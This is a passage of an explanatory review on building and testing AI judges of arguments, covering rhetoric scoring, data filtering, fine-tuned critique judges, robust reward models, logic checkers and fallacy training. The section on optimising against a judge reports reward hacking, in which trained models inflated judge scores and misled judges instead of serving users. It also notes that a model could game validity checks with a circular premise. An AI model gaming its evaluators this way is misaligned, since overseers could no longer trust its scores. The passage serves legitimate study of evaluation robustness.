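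In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) combined human and model labelling to study storytelling. They labelled passages on 11 features, such as conflict and sensory detail. One researcher labelled about 400 passages by hand, and others checked some of them. A large model then labelled tens of thousands more, and small classifiers trained on its labels were applied to about 13 million passages. On nine of the features, the classifiers' average agreement with the human labels was 0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha. People's agreement with one another was 0.75 for five of these features and 0.69 for the other four.

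The same approach could label texts by how well they support their claims, but it would need human labels consistent enough to learn from. The experts' weak agreement in the 2017 corpus suggests that such labels are harder to get for arguments than for stories.

Existing labels show that German documents in a large PDF collection were about 12 times as likely to contain analytical reasoning as those in FineWeb-2, a collection of web pages. Idahl and colleagues also examined Nemotron-CC, an English collection that sorts pages into quality tiers by a single score. Even its "high" tier contained some marketing and some pages with little information.

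### Comparing different descriptions of the same results

When a research paper claims a major advance, the wording alone doesn't show whether the claim is justified. Some papers make strong claims because their results are strong, so a program that counts strongly worded claims will penalise some good papers. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) addresses this by comparing each paper's abstract with other abstracts based on the same results.

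They applied the method to 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, the AI conference, between 2017 and 2025. A model first extracted the substance of each paper from its methods, experiments and results sections. Another model then used that material to write 30 new abstracts, each in the style of a different persona, such as a sleep-deprived PhD student or a famous researcher. Each new abstract had to be within 15 words of the original's length. GPT-4o then compared the original with each of the 30 and chose which of the two made stronger claims.

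Winning against a cautious persona means less than winning against a bold one, so a simple count of wins would not be enough. Qiu and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor a positive number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the chance that A wins is:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins 3/4 = 0.75 of the time. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 6 and 2 give the same answer. If each score is the natural logarithm of a strength, this is the reward-model formula from the first section.

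The researchers first had to estimate the personas' strengths. For each of the 435 possible pairs of personas, GPT-4o compared their abstracts for 20 papers, for a total of 8,700 comparisons. The researchers then calculated the strengths that made these results most likely. If there were only two personas, A and B, and A won 15 of 20 comparisons, the best estimate would be that A is three times as strong as B. With 30 personas, a computer has to find the strengths that best fit all the results.

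With the personas' strengths fixed, each original abstract gets the strength that best explains its wins and losses against them. An abstract that beat all 30 would get an infinite strength, because a higher value would always fit the results better. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by assuming in advance that extreme strengths are unlikely, which pulls the estimate towards the middle.

This separates wording from results. For example, two abstracts might both announce a major advance, though one paper halved the error rate and the other reduced it by 1%. The personas have an impressive result to describe for the first paper, so many of their abstracts will also make strong claims, and the original will win only some of its comparisons. For the second paper, they have a less impressive result to describe, so the same bold wording should win more often and get a higher score for rhetoric.

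This works only if the personas' claims depend on the results. A model told to write like a visionary might call even a 1% improvement a breakthrough, and then the comparison would correct for very little. Qiu and colleagues' scores had almost no correlation (−0.015) with the conference reviewers' ratings of the papers. We would expect this if the method had removed the influence of strong results, but a simple count of bold words might also have shown no correlation.

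In a test on 69 pairs of abstracts, the majority of about six raters with computer science degrees agreed with GPT-4o 88.4% of the time about which abstract made stronger claims. This supports GPT-4o's individual comparisons, but it doesn't test whether the final score is independent of the results.

The method also doesn't check whether a paper's results are real. If the authors invented their data, the personas will describe the same invented data, and a fraudulent paper with modest wording will get a low score for rhetoric. A high score doesn't prove that a paper exaggerates, because its results may deserve more enthusiasm than most of the personas showed.

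The method also needs many requests to a model. Each paper takes 61 (one extraction, 30 new abstracts and 30 comparisons), so a million documents would take 61 million. Eight randomly chosen personas ranked the papers in nearly the same order as all 30 (a correlation above 0.89), and using only eight would reduce the number to 17 requests per document. Qiu and colleagues also tried showing a model the abstract and results together and asking it to rate the exaggeration from 1 to 10. This takes only one request after the extraction, but most of the ratings were 2 or 3, so they did little to distinguish one paper from another.

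Developers have reason to consider when a document was written, because average rhetorical scores rose sharply after 2023. Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the rise to authors using language models. They divided the papers from 2024 and 2025 into ten groups by score and estimated that models had written 20.9% of the text in the boldest group and 9.0% in the most cautious one. Two thirds of the personas also wrote more boldly than the human authors. Recent papers may therefore make stronger claims than older ones for the same results.

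Research papers suit this method because they report their methods and results in separate sections. In a newspaper column, the writer's choice of which facts to mention is part of the persuasion, and a model that extracted those facts would carry the bias into every new version. Developers can also use the new abstracts to train reward models on pairs of texts with the same content and different wording.

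### Why most of what a filter keeps may be unwanted

A filter that makes few mistakes can still produce a poor collection if the wanted documents are rare. Suppose 1% of a million documents contain the kind of argument a developer wants, and a filter catches 90% of these but wrongly passes 5% of the rest.

The filter keeps 9,000 of the 10,000 wanted documents. It also keeps 5% of the 990,000 others, which is 49,500. Only about 15% of the 58,500 documents it keeps are wanted.

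A second filter can improve this greatly if it makes different mistakes. The table shows two cases, both assuming that the second filter also catches 90% of the wanted documents that reach it. In one, it passes 5% of the unwanted documents, as the first filter did. In the other, it passes half of them, because the features that cause errors in the first filter often cause errors in the second too.

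| Stage | Wanted documents | Unwanted documents | Share wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
| After the first filter | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| After a second filter with independent mistakes | 8,100 | 2,475 | 77% |
| After a second filter with similar mistakes | 8,100 | 24,750 | 25% |

Filtering reduces the number of documents that people must read to rate the arguments. To find 100 wanted documents, raters would have to read about 10,000 from the original collection, 650 after the first filter, or 131 after two filters that make independent mistakes.

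The EMI score and propella-1's label for reasoning might work poorly together because both respond to the language of argument and could pass the same documents that lack substance. A better second stage would check something else, such as whether the cited sources exist and support the claims. Checking sources is slow, but the second stage would examine only 58,500 documents instead of a million. Even Qiu and colleagues' full method would need about 3.6 million requests at that stage, instead of 61 million.

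The example also assumes that the first filter catches 90% of the wanted documents while passing only 5% of the others, which a filter with an AUC of 0.825, like that of the 2026 EMI score, could not do. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a filter with that AUC that passes 5% of the unwanted documents would catch about 37% of the wanted ones, and only 7% of what it kept would be wanted. With the German study's AUC of 0.72, it would catch about 21%, and 4% of what it kept would be wanted. These calculations assume that the developer only wants text that people would describe as evidence-based, which is easier to recognise than a good argument.

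Starting with a better source can help as much as adding a filter. Suppose wanted documents made up 1% of web pages but 12% of PDFs. A filter that kept 90% of the wanted PDFs and 5% of the others would produce a collection in which 71% of the documents were wanted. But a model trained on that collection would see mostly the sort of argument that people publish as PDFs.

It also matters which good arguments a filter rejects. Losing 10% of them at random would do little harm. But if the filter rejects mainly those in plain language, the good arguments left in the training data will be mostly in formal language, and the model may learn to associate formal language with good arguments.

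### Whether selected text changes how a model judges

Even a perfect filter might not improve a model's judgement. Idahl and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether filtering with their labels produces better models of any kind, and they call testing this the most important next step.

*Register Always Matters* (2025) shows that the type of text used in pretraining affects a model's general abilities. Models trained on descriptions and how-to instructions did best on standard benchmarks, while those trained on text that presents information in order to persuade were among the worst. The model trained on opinion pieces ranked fourth, and adding opinion pieces to a mixture of instructional and informational text improved the results considerably. Removing opinion pieces because they lack the language of evidence could therefore make a model worse in other ways.

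Depth of reasoning also matters, at least in fine-tuning. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) found that models did better on reasoning tasks after training on long step-by-step solutions than after training on more varied but shorter and noisier ones, which averaged about 550 tokens. The long solutions made the models slightly worse at following instructions. Choosing the longest solutions from a large, noisy collection also helped a great deal. But a long solution isn't necessarily sound, and a judge trained this way might learn to favour length, which is already a common bias.

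Neither study tested how well the models judged arguments, and no published pretraining experiment seems to have done so. Models that score better on reasoning benchmarks might also judge arguments better, since a judge has to follow an argument to find its flaws. However, Cooper and colleagues found that longer reasoning hardly improved models' ratings of philosophical critiques, so that benefit is far from certain.

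Zahraei and colleagues' experiment with an invented person showed that training on documents without ratings can change a model's judgement. But they trained the model heavily on one-sided material about a single subject, and its judgement got worse. It doesn't follow that training on well-supported arguments about many subjects would make a model apply stricter standards of evidence in general.

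A model trained only on good arguments might judge arguments poorly, because its training data would contain few bad ones or explanations of their flaws. Peer reviews, replies and court judgments that explain why one side lost may be more useful than a larger number of sound essays. None of the tools described here looks specifically for such text, although propella-1's labels for reviews and conversations could narrow the search.

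A developer could settle much of this by continuing the pretraining of four copies of one model on equal amounts of text, matched for topic, length and date. One copy would get documents that people had confirmed were well supported, another documents with high EMI scores, a third criticism of other people's arguments, and the fourth a random selection. The developer would then ask each copy to rate arguments in which either the wording or the evidence had changed. If the copy trained on documents with high EMI scores became more sensitive to wording and no better at noticing changes in the evidence, filtering by EMI score would have taught it to respond to rhetoric rather than evidence.

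## Fine-tuning a judge on rated arguments

A developer who already has rated arguments can train a model to predict the ratings. The most direct test so far is *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 experiment by the team behind Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated critiques. The team fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B to rate how well a critique works against a position. They had very little training data, and the only training set whose size they report held 343 critiques.

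### Rating a critique with one digit

Models usually write out their reasoning before rating these critiques. The ratings vary from run to run, so getting a reliable rating takes several runs. Training a model to reason well would also require examples of good reasoning, but the experts mostly gave numerical ratings with few comments. Writing out their reasoning would have taken much longer.

The team therefore asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning before it. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The team took the probabilities of the ten digits, rescaled them to add up to one, and used them as weights to average the digits, so the same critique always gets the same rating. If the probabilities are 0.2 for 3, 0.5 for 4 and 0.3 for 5, the rating is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1.

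Before any training, Qwen ranked critiques almost as well without reasoning as with it. Its ranking error, which is lower when a model's order is closer to the expert's, was 0.108 when it answered with a single digit and 0.100 when it reasoned first and the team averaged three runs. Skipping the reasoning raised the error more for Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, from 0.050 to 0.065.

Neither the average of the model's predicted ratings nor the exact digit was an adequate training target on its own. Suppose the expert's rating is equivalent to a 4. If the team had trained only on the average, the model could have succeeded by giving half its probability to 0 and half to 8. Training only on the exact digit would have penalized a 5 as much as a 9, although another expert might well have given a 5.

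To solve this, the team used a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, r, as the training target. The target share for each digit k is proportional to e^(−(k − r)² / 2σ²), where σ sets the width of the curve. With r = 4 and σ = 1, the target is about 40% for the digit 4, 24% each for 3 and 5, 5% each for 2 and 6, and almost nothing for the rest. Training minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ q(k) ln p(k), where q(k) is the target share and p(k) is the model's probability. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the curve, so it penalises near misses less than large errors.

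The team left the model's original parameters unchanged and trained a small adapter using a common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The adapter adds a correction to some of the model's weight matrices, which are large grids of parameters. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, with a shared dimension of 16 here. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, this means training 160,000 parameters instead of 25 million.

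### What the training changed

The team split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways and trained a separate judge on each training set. All five judges ranked new critiques better than the original model did. They closed about half the gap between the original model and Opus 4.8, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both Claude models reasoned first and had three attempts.

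The team trained these judges for three epochs (passes through their training sets), which turned out to be too few. It trained another judge for twelve epochs on one of the five divisions. It also tested the judges on Mandarin translations of the critiques.

| Judge | Ranking error, English | Ranking error, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| After 3 epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
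| After 12 epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

Training for twelve epochs cut the English error by more than half, even though this judge trained on only 262 critiques because the team held some back for validation. The resulting error is close to Opus 4.8's 0.050, but that figure comes from a different set of critiques, so it doesn't establish that the smaller model is as accurate. By the twelfth epoch, the judge reproduced its training ratings almost exactly. It didn't get worse on new examples, although that often happens when a model fits its training data this closely. The team has tried this on only one split of the data.

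The experts' ratings contain some noise, so no judge should be able to match them perfectly. According to the research group Epoch AI, the dataset's creators estimate that the best possible judge would reach a correlation of about 0.85 with the experts' average ratings. One person rated nearly all the critiques, so a judge could lower its error by learning that person's quirks, and a test set with the same rater wouldn't expose this. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) that the dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. That is more than four times the number of critiques the judges trained on.

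Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set included 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model gave them an average of 0.72 and rated 29% at 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none that high. Among 42 human-written critiques that the expert had rated equally low, the share the model rated at 0.9 or higher fell from 10% to zero.

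Part of this change may come from the model scoring all critiques lower. The experts' ratings are low on average, so a model that had learned only to score lower would also stop giving 0.9 to bad critiques. The team gives no matching figure for good critiques. The lower ranking error is better evidence, because reducing every score by the same amount wouldn't change the order.

### Whether the judge learned substance or style

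Models wrote most of the weak critiques, so the ranking error could also fall just because the judge learned to mark down the models' style.

The team tested the judges on reworded critiques. The trained judges kept their advantage over the original model, so they had not simply memorised phrases from the training set. Each critique's rating also stayed very close to the rating it received in its original wording.

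However, the original model's ratings were almost as stable under rewording, even though it gave many worthless critiques high scores. Inconsistency was therefore not its main problem. Fluent nonsense usually stays fluent when reworded, so a judge that rewards fluency will give both versions similar scores.

Translation changes the surface of a text more thoroughly. The judges trained for three epochs did worse than the original model on the Mandarin critiques in two of the five divisions. The twelve-epoch judge did almost as well in Mandarin as in English, which suggests that the earlier judges needed more training. But the team tested the twelve-epoch judge on only one division, which was not one of the two where the Mandarin results had got worse.

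The team acknowledges that a judge could still rely on superficial cues that survive rewording, such as length or resemblance to a standard objection. A long critique usually stays long when translated, and the failed critique about Aunt Dahlia would sound like a familiar point in any wording.

The dataset also contains the successful version of that critique, which blames the right premise, so comparing the two would make a stronger test. A judge that rates them far apart must be responding to more than the type of objection. The team reports no test on pairs like this.

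### Training on scientific arguments

In science, a label can record whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. This is narrower than a rating of a whole argument but easier to check. In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) trained the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on seven tasks from scientific writing.

| Task | What the model does |
|---|---|
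| Claim detection | Finds the testable claims in a grant abstract |
| Evidence detection | Decides whether a sentence supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither |
| Evidence classification | Decides whether relevant evidence supports or refutes a claim |
| Stance detection | Decides whether an author's reply accepts a reviewer's point, disputes it or does neither |
| Rebuttal writing | Replies to a reviewer's criticism |
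| Meta-review writing | Combines several reviews into a summary and recommendation |
| Answer composition | Answers a question using passages from a paper |

Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona gave a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3,000 examples with the correct answers and had it write a few sentences justifying each answer. They fine-tuned the small models on these justifications and the answers. They then used reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded correct answers but also rewarded reasoning that was consistent and drew on the source text.

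A judge trained with this method could learn to defend a conclusion instead of testing it, because the larger model had to justify the supplied answer even if it was wrong. In one published example, the question is which metrics to use when comparing an image-recognition system with its rivals. The supplied answer lists one real metric and three techniques that a rival system used, which are not metrics.

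The small models improved greatly on most tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model overtook OpenAI's o3 at stance detection, where o3 was right only 49.5% of the time. Its score for rebuttals, which measures similarity to what the real authors wrote, rose from 0.13 to 0.85. But even unrelated English text usually scores far above 0.13 on this measure, so the untrained model probably failed to produce a usable reply. Much of the gain may come from learning the required format.

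Progress was smaller on the two tasks that involve weighing evidence. In evidence detection, 98% of the test sentences have no bearing on the claim. The 1-billion-parameter model reached 99.5% accuracy, but its F1 score, which depends on finding the rare cases, was only 33%. A model that always answered "neither" would do about as well. In evidence classification, the model's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 65% with supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 47% with reinforcement learning. Answering "supports" every time would have scored 63%.

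Written reasoning also helped less with evidence than with other tasks. When Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona removed it from the supervised training, claim detection accuracy fell from 93.5% to 48%, but the F1 score for evidence classification hardly changed (60.7% with reasoning and 60.2% without).

Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona cite answer composition as evidence of transfer, because it improved during reinforcement learning even though they had left it out of that stage. But the models had already practised the task during supervised fine-tuning, and in a separate comparison using the smaller model, scores for it fell slightly during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested only scientific text and scored the written answers only by automatic comparison with human ones. The study shows that small models can learn particular skills from a few thousand examples, but not that they can judge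 unfamiliar arguments.

### Pairs that isolate substance or style

In both experiments, the models trained on whatever mixture of substance and style the examples contained. A developer can instead write pairs of arguments that separate the two. The table shows two invented pairs about whether a town should replace a crossroads with a roundabout.

| What differs | Version A | Version B | Correct label |
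|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | "The county chose six crossroads at random and built roundabouts there. Injury crashes fell by half. At the other crossroads, they did not change." | "The county chose six crossroads at random and built roundabouts there. Injury crashes fell by half. At the other crossroads, they also fell by half." | A is better |
| Style | "The county chose six crossroads at random and built roundabouts there. Injury crashes fell by half. At the other crossroads, they did not change." | "Following the installation of roundabouts at six randomly selected crossroads, the county recorded a 50% reduction in injury collisions. No change occurred at the remaining crossroads." | Tie |

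In the first pair, changing a few words removes the reason to think the roundabouts made any difference. In the second, almost every word changes but the evidence stays the same.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used pairs with these two kinds of label to train reward models for general questions. In their method, Crome, a language model first lists five qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse in one of these qualities, and the better version gets the higher label.

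These rewrites may also change the style. If the worse versions tend to be shorter, the reward model could learn to prefer long answers. Crome corrects for this by reusing pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. For example, neither of the arguments about roundabouts helps decide whether a library should open on Sundays. If the reward model still prefers the longer one, it is responding to something other than relevant content, and training reduces that preference.

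The training loss depends on the difference between the two scores, Δ = r(A) − r(B). When A is better, the loss is −ln σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) is the predicted chance that a rater prefers A, from the Bradley–Terry formula in the first section. For a tie, the loss is −½[ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]. If the model scores A two points higher, the loss is 0.13 when A is better and 1.13 when the answers are tied. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69 in both cases, which is the lowest possible loss for a tie. When one answer is better, the model can get a much lower loss by scoring that answer higher.

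Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers from other questions. The table gives the percentage of pairs each ranked correctly when built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

| Reward model | New pairs from the training source | RewardBench, a general test | reWordBench, the same test with altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
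| Standard | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

The alterations in reWordBench include paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant additions, and most leave the meaning unchanged. They reduced Crome's accuracy by 19.8% and RRM's by 21.5%, on a slightly different average. Much of Crome's lead on altered text therefore comes from its higher accuracy on the original text.

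On new pairs from the source of its training data, Crome did slightly worse than the standard model. We would expect this if style helps predict the raters' preferences in that source. A developer who tested only on such pairs would have missed the improvement. The conceptual reasoning judge has so far been tested only on critiques from its own dataset, whether original, reworded or translated.

Reward models were more robust when they trained on ties as well as on the better and worse versions, however Srivastava and colleagues made the ties. Ties made with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, while ties made by rewriting the losing answer to match the content of the winning one gave the best results on reWordBench.

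A simple paraphrase can accidentally change an argument's evidence as well as its style. If version B of the style pair above had left out the words "randomly selected", it would have been a weaker argument, and labelling the pair a tie would have taught the model to ignore a real difference in the evidence. Someone would need to check the pairs for such slips.

Crome also relies on a language model to list the qualities that matter. The list might include confidence or polish, and training would then reinforce the preference it was supposed to remove. For arguments, a developer could instead choose the qualities by hand, such as whether the premises are true and whether they support the conclusion. Srivastava and colleagues did not test Crome on rated arguments, and nobody else seems to have either.

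### Removing style inside the model

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, a reward model designed not to need special pairs. A standard reward model converts a question and answer into a long list of numbers, and a final layer turns the list into a score. CausalRM splits the information into two parts, and its final layer uses only the "causal" part.

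Several further components keep the parts separate. A second scorer is trained to predict the raters' preferences from the "non-causal" part, while the rest of the model is trained to make it fail. This pushes information that helps predict preferences into the causal part. Another component is trained to reconstruct the original list from both parts, so the model can't just discard information. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold, which should keep out details that don't help predict preferences.

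CausalRM was less sensitive to style than standard reward models. On mathematics, its average score hardly varied with answer length. In another test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and to a random 30% of all answers in the test data. Training on the altered data instead of the unaltered data lowered the standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

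For judging arguments, though, "causal" overstates what CausalRM does. The model never learns which features are style. It keeps whatever best predicts the raters' choices, so if raters consistently preferred eloquent arguments, eloquence would help predict their choices and could end up in the causal part. The test with the added phrase shows that the method can resist an obvious false cue, but the original answers in that test still contained better predictors of the labels. Pairs like Crome's provide information that CausalRM lacks, because their labels mark a particular difference as irrelevant.

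### Optimising a model against the judge

A good judge could serve as the reward model for training another model to write arguments. Nobody seems to have tried this with a judge trained on expert ratings of arguments. The team that built the conceptual reasoning judge calls this a natural next step and expects reward hacking to be a major challenge.

Cooper and colleagues have taken a smaller step by using a model to rate newly written arguments. They give it the rubric and, as examples, the existing rated arguments against the same position. They describe its ratings as fairly accurate, but they use them only to measure how well models argue, not to train them.

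The closest experiment used general requests instead of arguments. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treated the ratings of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. It trained smaller judges to reproduce these ratings on a scale from 0 to 9, then trained other models to get high ratings from the smaller judges. As in the conceptual reasoning experiment, each rating was an average of the digits weighted by their probabilities.

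Every run ended in severe reward hacking when the judge gave a rating without reasoning first. The smaller judges' ratings rose, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the large model's ratings eventually fell. Using a larger judge only delayed the problem. Neither giving the judge a rubric for each request nor penalising the trained model for moving too far from its starting point prevented it.

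By contrast, models trained against judges that had learned to reason from the large model's own reasoning received very high ratings from both those judges and the large model. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one such model, they found that it was misleading the judges instead of doing what users had asked. The same outputs also did well on a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1. A high rating from a second judge therefore does not rule out reward hacking.

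The judges' accuracy on ordinary outputs also did not predict how well they would resist exploitation by models trained against them. A 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason had 0.88 agreement with the large model, where 1 is perfect. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned had 0.86, yet the large model gave much higher ratings to the models trained against the smaller judge. These judges had about 164,000 training examples. The conceptual reasoning judge had only a few hundred and also rates without reasoning, so a model could probably learn to exploit it.

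In mathematics, researchers can check for reward hacking by comparing a model's answers with the correct ones. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models against several reward models and counted how many problems each solved. Models trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of problems like those in training, compared with 67.8% for models trained with the standard reward model. The rewards and the share of correct answers rose together. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information without splitting it, was almost as accurate as the standard reward model at ranking answers (66.1% against 67.9%). But the model trained with it solved only 48.0% of the problems, down from 66.9% before reinforcement learning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), rewards also rose while accuracy fell when the judge had no opposing critic to help it.

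Srivastava and colleagues tried a milder kind of optimisation, in which the reward model picks the best of several answers. When each reward model chose from 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the standard model's 22% of the time, with ties in the rest. On a safety test, though, choosing from more answers made harmful responses more common with every reward model. As the number of answers increased from 2 to 32, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome and from 32.8% to 42.1% with the standard model.

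A developer who trained a model to write philosophical critiques would have no answer key to reveal such a decline. Experts would have to rate samples of the model's critiques throughout training, without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge's scores kept rising after the experts' ratings had levelled off, the model would probably be learning to get higher scores without writing better critiques.

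## Rewarding valid logic and consistency

Expert ratings and debate verdicts depend on someone's opinion of an argument, but a program can check some other properties. It can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a model gives the same answer when the order of two options is swapped, and, in simple cases, whether the model changes its beliefs by the right amount after seeing new evidence.

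An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A judge is consistent if its answers don't contradict one another or change for irrelevant reasons. Neither validity nor consistency guarantees that a conclusion is true.

### Checking one argument with a program

Suppose someone argues: "If a crossroads has a roundabout, nobody gets hurt there. Mill Lane has a roundabout. So nobody gets hurt at Mill Lane." A person or a model first has to translate this into symbols. Let R mean that Mill Lane has a roundabout, and N that nobody gets hurt there. The first premise is R → N (if R, then N), the second is R, and the conclusion is N.

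The program then searches the four possible situations for a counterexample, which is one where the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

| R | N | R → N | Are both premises true? | Is the conclusion true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | Yes | Yes |
| True | False | False | No | No |
| False | True | True | No | Yes |
| False | False | True | No | No |

Both premises are true only in the first row, where the conclusion is also true, so the argument is valid. But it is a bad argument, because people do get hurt at roundabouts. The program can't detect this because it has only the formula R → N and no information about roads.

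The check does catch the reverse argument, that Mill Lane must have a roundabout because nobody gets hurt there. The third row is a counterexample, because a quiet crossroads can be safe without a roundabout.

The check also rejects many good arguments. The first section's plain letter reports that injury crashes halved at six similar crossroads. That supports building a roundabout but doesn't guarantee that it would work, so the argument isn't valid. Adding the premise "If roundabouts halved crashes at six similar crossroads, one would reduce crashes here" makes it valid, but moves all the doubt into that premise, which the program can't assess. Adding a premise like this can make any argument valid, however bad it is. A model rewarded only for validity could learn to add a premise stating that the conclusion follows.

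Training on logic may still be worthwhile, because models tend to confuse an argument's form with its subject. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that content affects how models reason, as it does for people, and suggested that fully consistent reasoning would probably require changes to training.

### Rewarding analyses that a program can check

The philosopher Gregor Betz uses checks like this in the Argunauts project, which trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to analyse arguments. *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025) describes four core tasks. The model marks the claims in a text, maps which claims support or attack others, rewrites an argument as numbered premises and a conclusion, and translates it into formulas. Ten further tasks combine these or build on an earlier analysis, for example by requiring the map to match the marked text.

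The rewards come from about 40 pass-or-fail checks, such as whether the model left the source text unchanged, whether its formulas are well formed, whether the conclusion follows, and whether every premise is needed.

A failed check also produces an error message, which Betz uses to build further training examples. In his arithmetic example, a model answers "8 × 7" with 56, 65 and "Yes". One training pair marks 56 as better than 65. Another adds the instruction to mix up the digits and marks 65 as better than 56, which shows the model what distinguishes the two answers. If every answer is wrong, a pair can still mark 65 as better than "Yes" because 65 is at least a number. The model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely without a separate reward model. The exercises get harder as the model masters the simpler tasks.

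The model learned to rewrite arguments as premises and conclusions after about 4 rounds of training, and to translate them into valid formulas after about 20. It was less successful at making maps match marked texts, and it did not learn to combine marked texts with logical formulas.

These skills did not carry over well to conversation. Betz gave the model a text arguing that school uniforms reduce crime, with figures such as a 34% fall in assaults in one district. The model first replied that the text contained no clear argument. It later reconstructed an argument with the right conclusion, but the three premises were about bullying and belonging and included none of the crime figures. Betz has not published benchmark results, and nobody has tested whether the training makes a model a better judge.

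In one of Betz's examples, a text argues that wealthy interests are gaining power over American elections because Super PACs, a type of campaign fund, are reshaping the system. The model solution makes the argument valid by adding a premise that links that change to the power of wealthy interests. The program can't check whether the added premise is true, but writing it down lets a judge see what the argument depends on.

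### Training against fallacies

Some errors, such as attacking the speaker or generalising from a few cases, are hard to express as formulas. Mouchel, Paul and colleagues trained models to avoid them in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (2025). They started with 1,968 arguments of 5 to 20 words, which they assumed were sound. ChatGPT wrote four fallacious counterparts to each argument, giving 7,872 pairs. The counterparts covered 13 types of fallacy, in proportions taken from an existing collection. Faulty generalisations made up 18%, personal attacks 12%, and equivocation, which uses a word in two senses, 2%.

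Mouchel and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on the original arguments, then trained them to prefer those to the fallacies. In their own method, FIPO, a small classifier attached to the model must also name each fallacy. This adds a second loss to the usual preference loss:

−[w₀ ln P₀ + wₖ ln Pₖ]

P₀ is the probability the classifier gives to "not a fallacy" for the sound argument, and Pₖ is the probability it gives to the correct type for the fallacious one. The weight wₖ is that type's share of the training data, and w₀ equals the smallest share. Failing to recognise a faulty generalisation therefore carries about nine times the weight of failing to recognise a sound argument. This weighting may suit a model that writes arguments, but a judge model trained with it could label too many sound arguments as fallacies.

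GPT-4 found fallacies in 34.5% of the arguments Llama 2 wrote before preference training and 17% of those it wrote after training with FIPO. For Mistral, the rate fell from 32.5% to 19.5%. Llama 2's improvement came entirely from making fewer faulty generalisations, which fell from 27.5% of its arguments to 7%. All other fallacies together rose from 7% to 10%.

On 100 topics from a different source, Llama 2's overall fallacy rate fell from 58% to 45%, but its rate of faulty generalisations did not fall (17% before and 18% after). A standard preference method without the classifier did just as well on these topics, at 44%. In an earlier test, a prompt that defined fallacies, gave two examples and told the untrained models to avoid them cut Llama 2's rate from 55% to 21% and Mistral's from 38% to 18%. The topics differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but training had no obvious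 advantage over a good prompt.

The results also depend on what GPT-4 counts as a fallacy. The majority of three crowdworkers agreed with it on 95.5% of arguments, but they saw GPT-4's label, which may have influenced them. GPT-4 never reported four of the 13 fallacy types. It also found many fallacies in the output of models trained only on supposedly sound arguments. Either many of those arguments were faulty, or GPT-4 tends to call any short claim without evidence a generalisation. Mouchel and colleagues evaluated the arguments the models wrote, not how well the models judged other people's arguments.

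### Computing a verdict from scored arguments

Most disputes have reasons on both sides, so a judge must weigh those reasons as well as check them. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between language models and a fixed formula. One model writes short arguments for and against a claim, and another scores each argument from 0 to 1. The formula then computes the claim's strength. The verdict is "true" if the strength is at least 2/3, "false" if it is at most 1/3, and "uncertain" in between.

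The formula first combines the scores on each side:

1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₖ)

The claim starts at 0.5, and its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (support − attack). Suppose two arguments for building a roundabout score 0.6 and 0.5, and one argument against it scores 0.3. The combined support is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75, and the verdict is "true". If the opposing argument had scored 0.6, the strength would be 0.6 and the verdict "uncertain".

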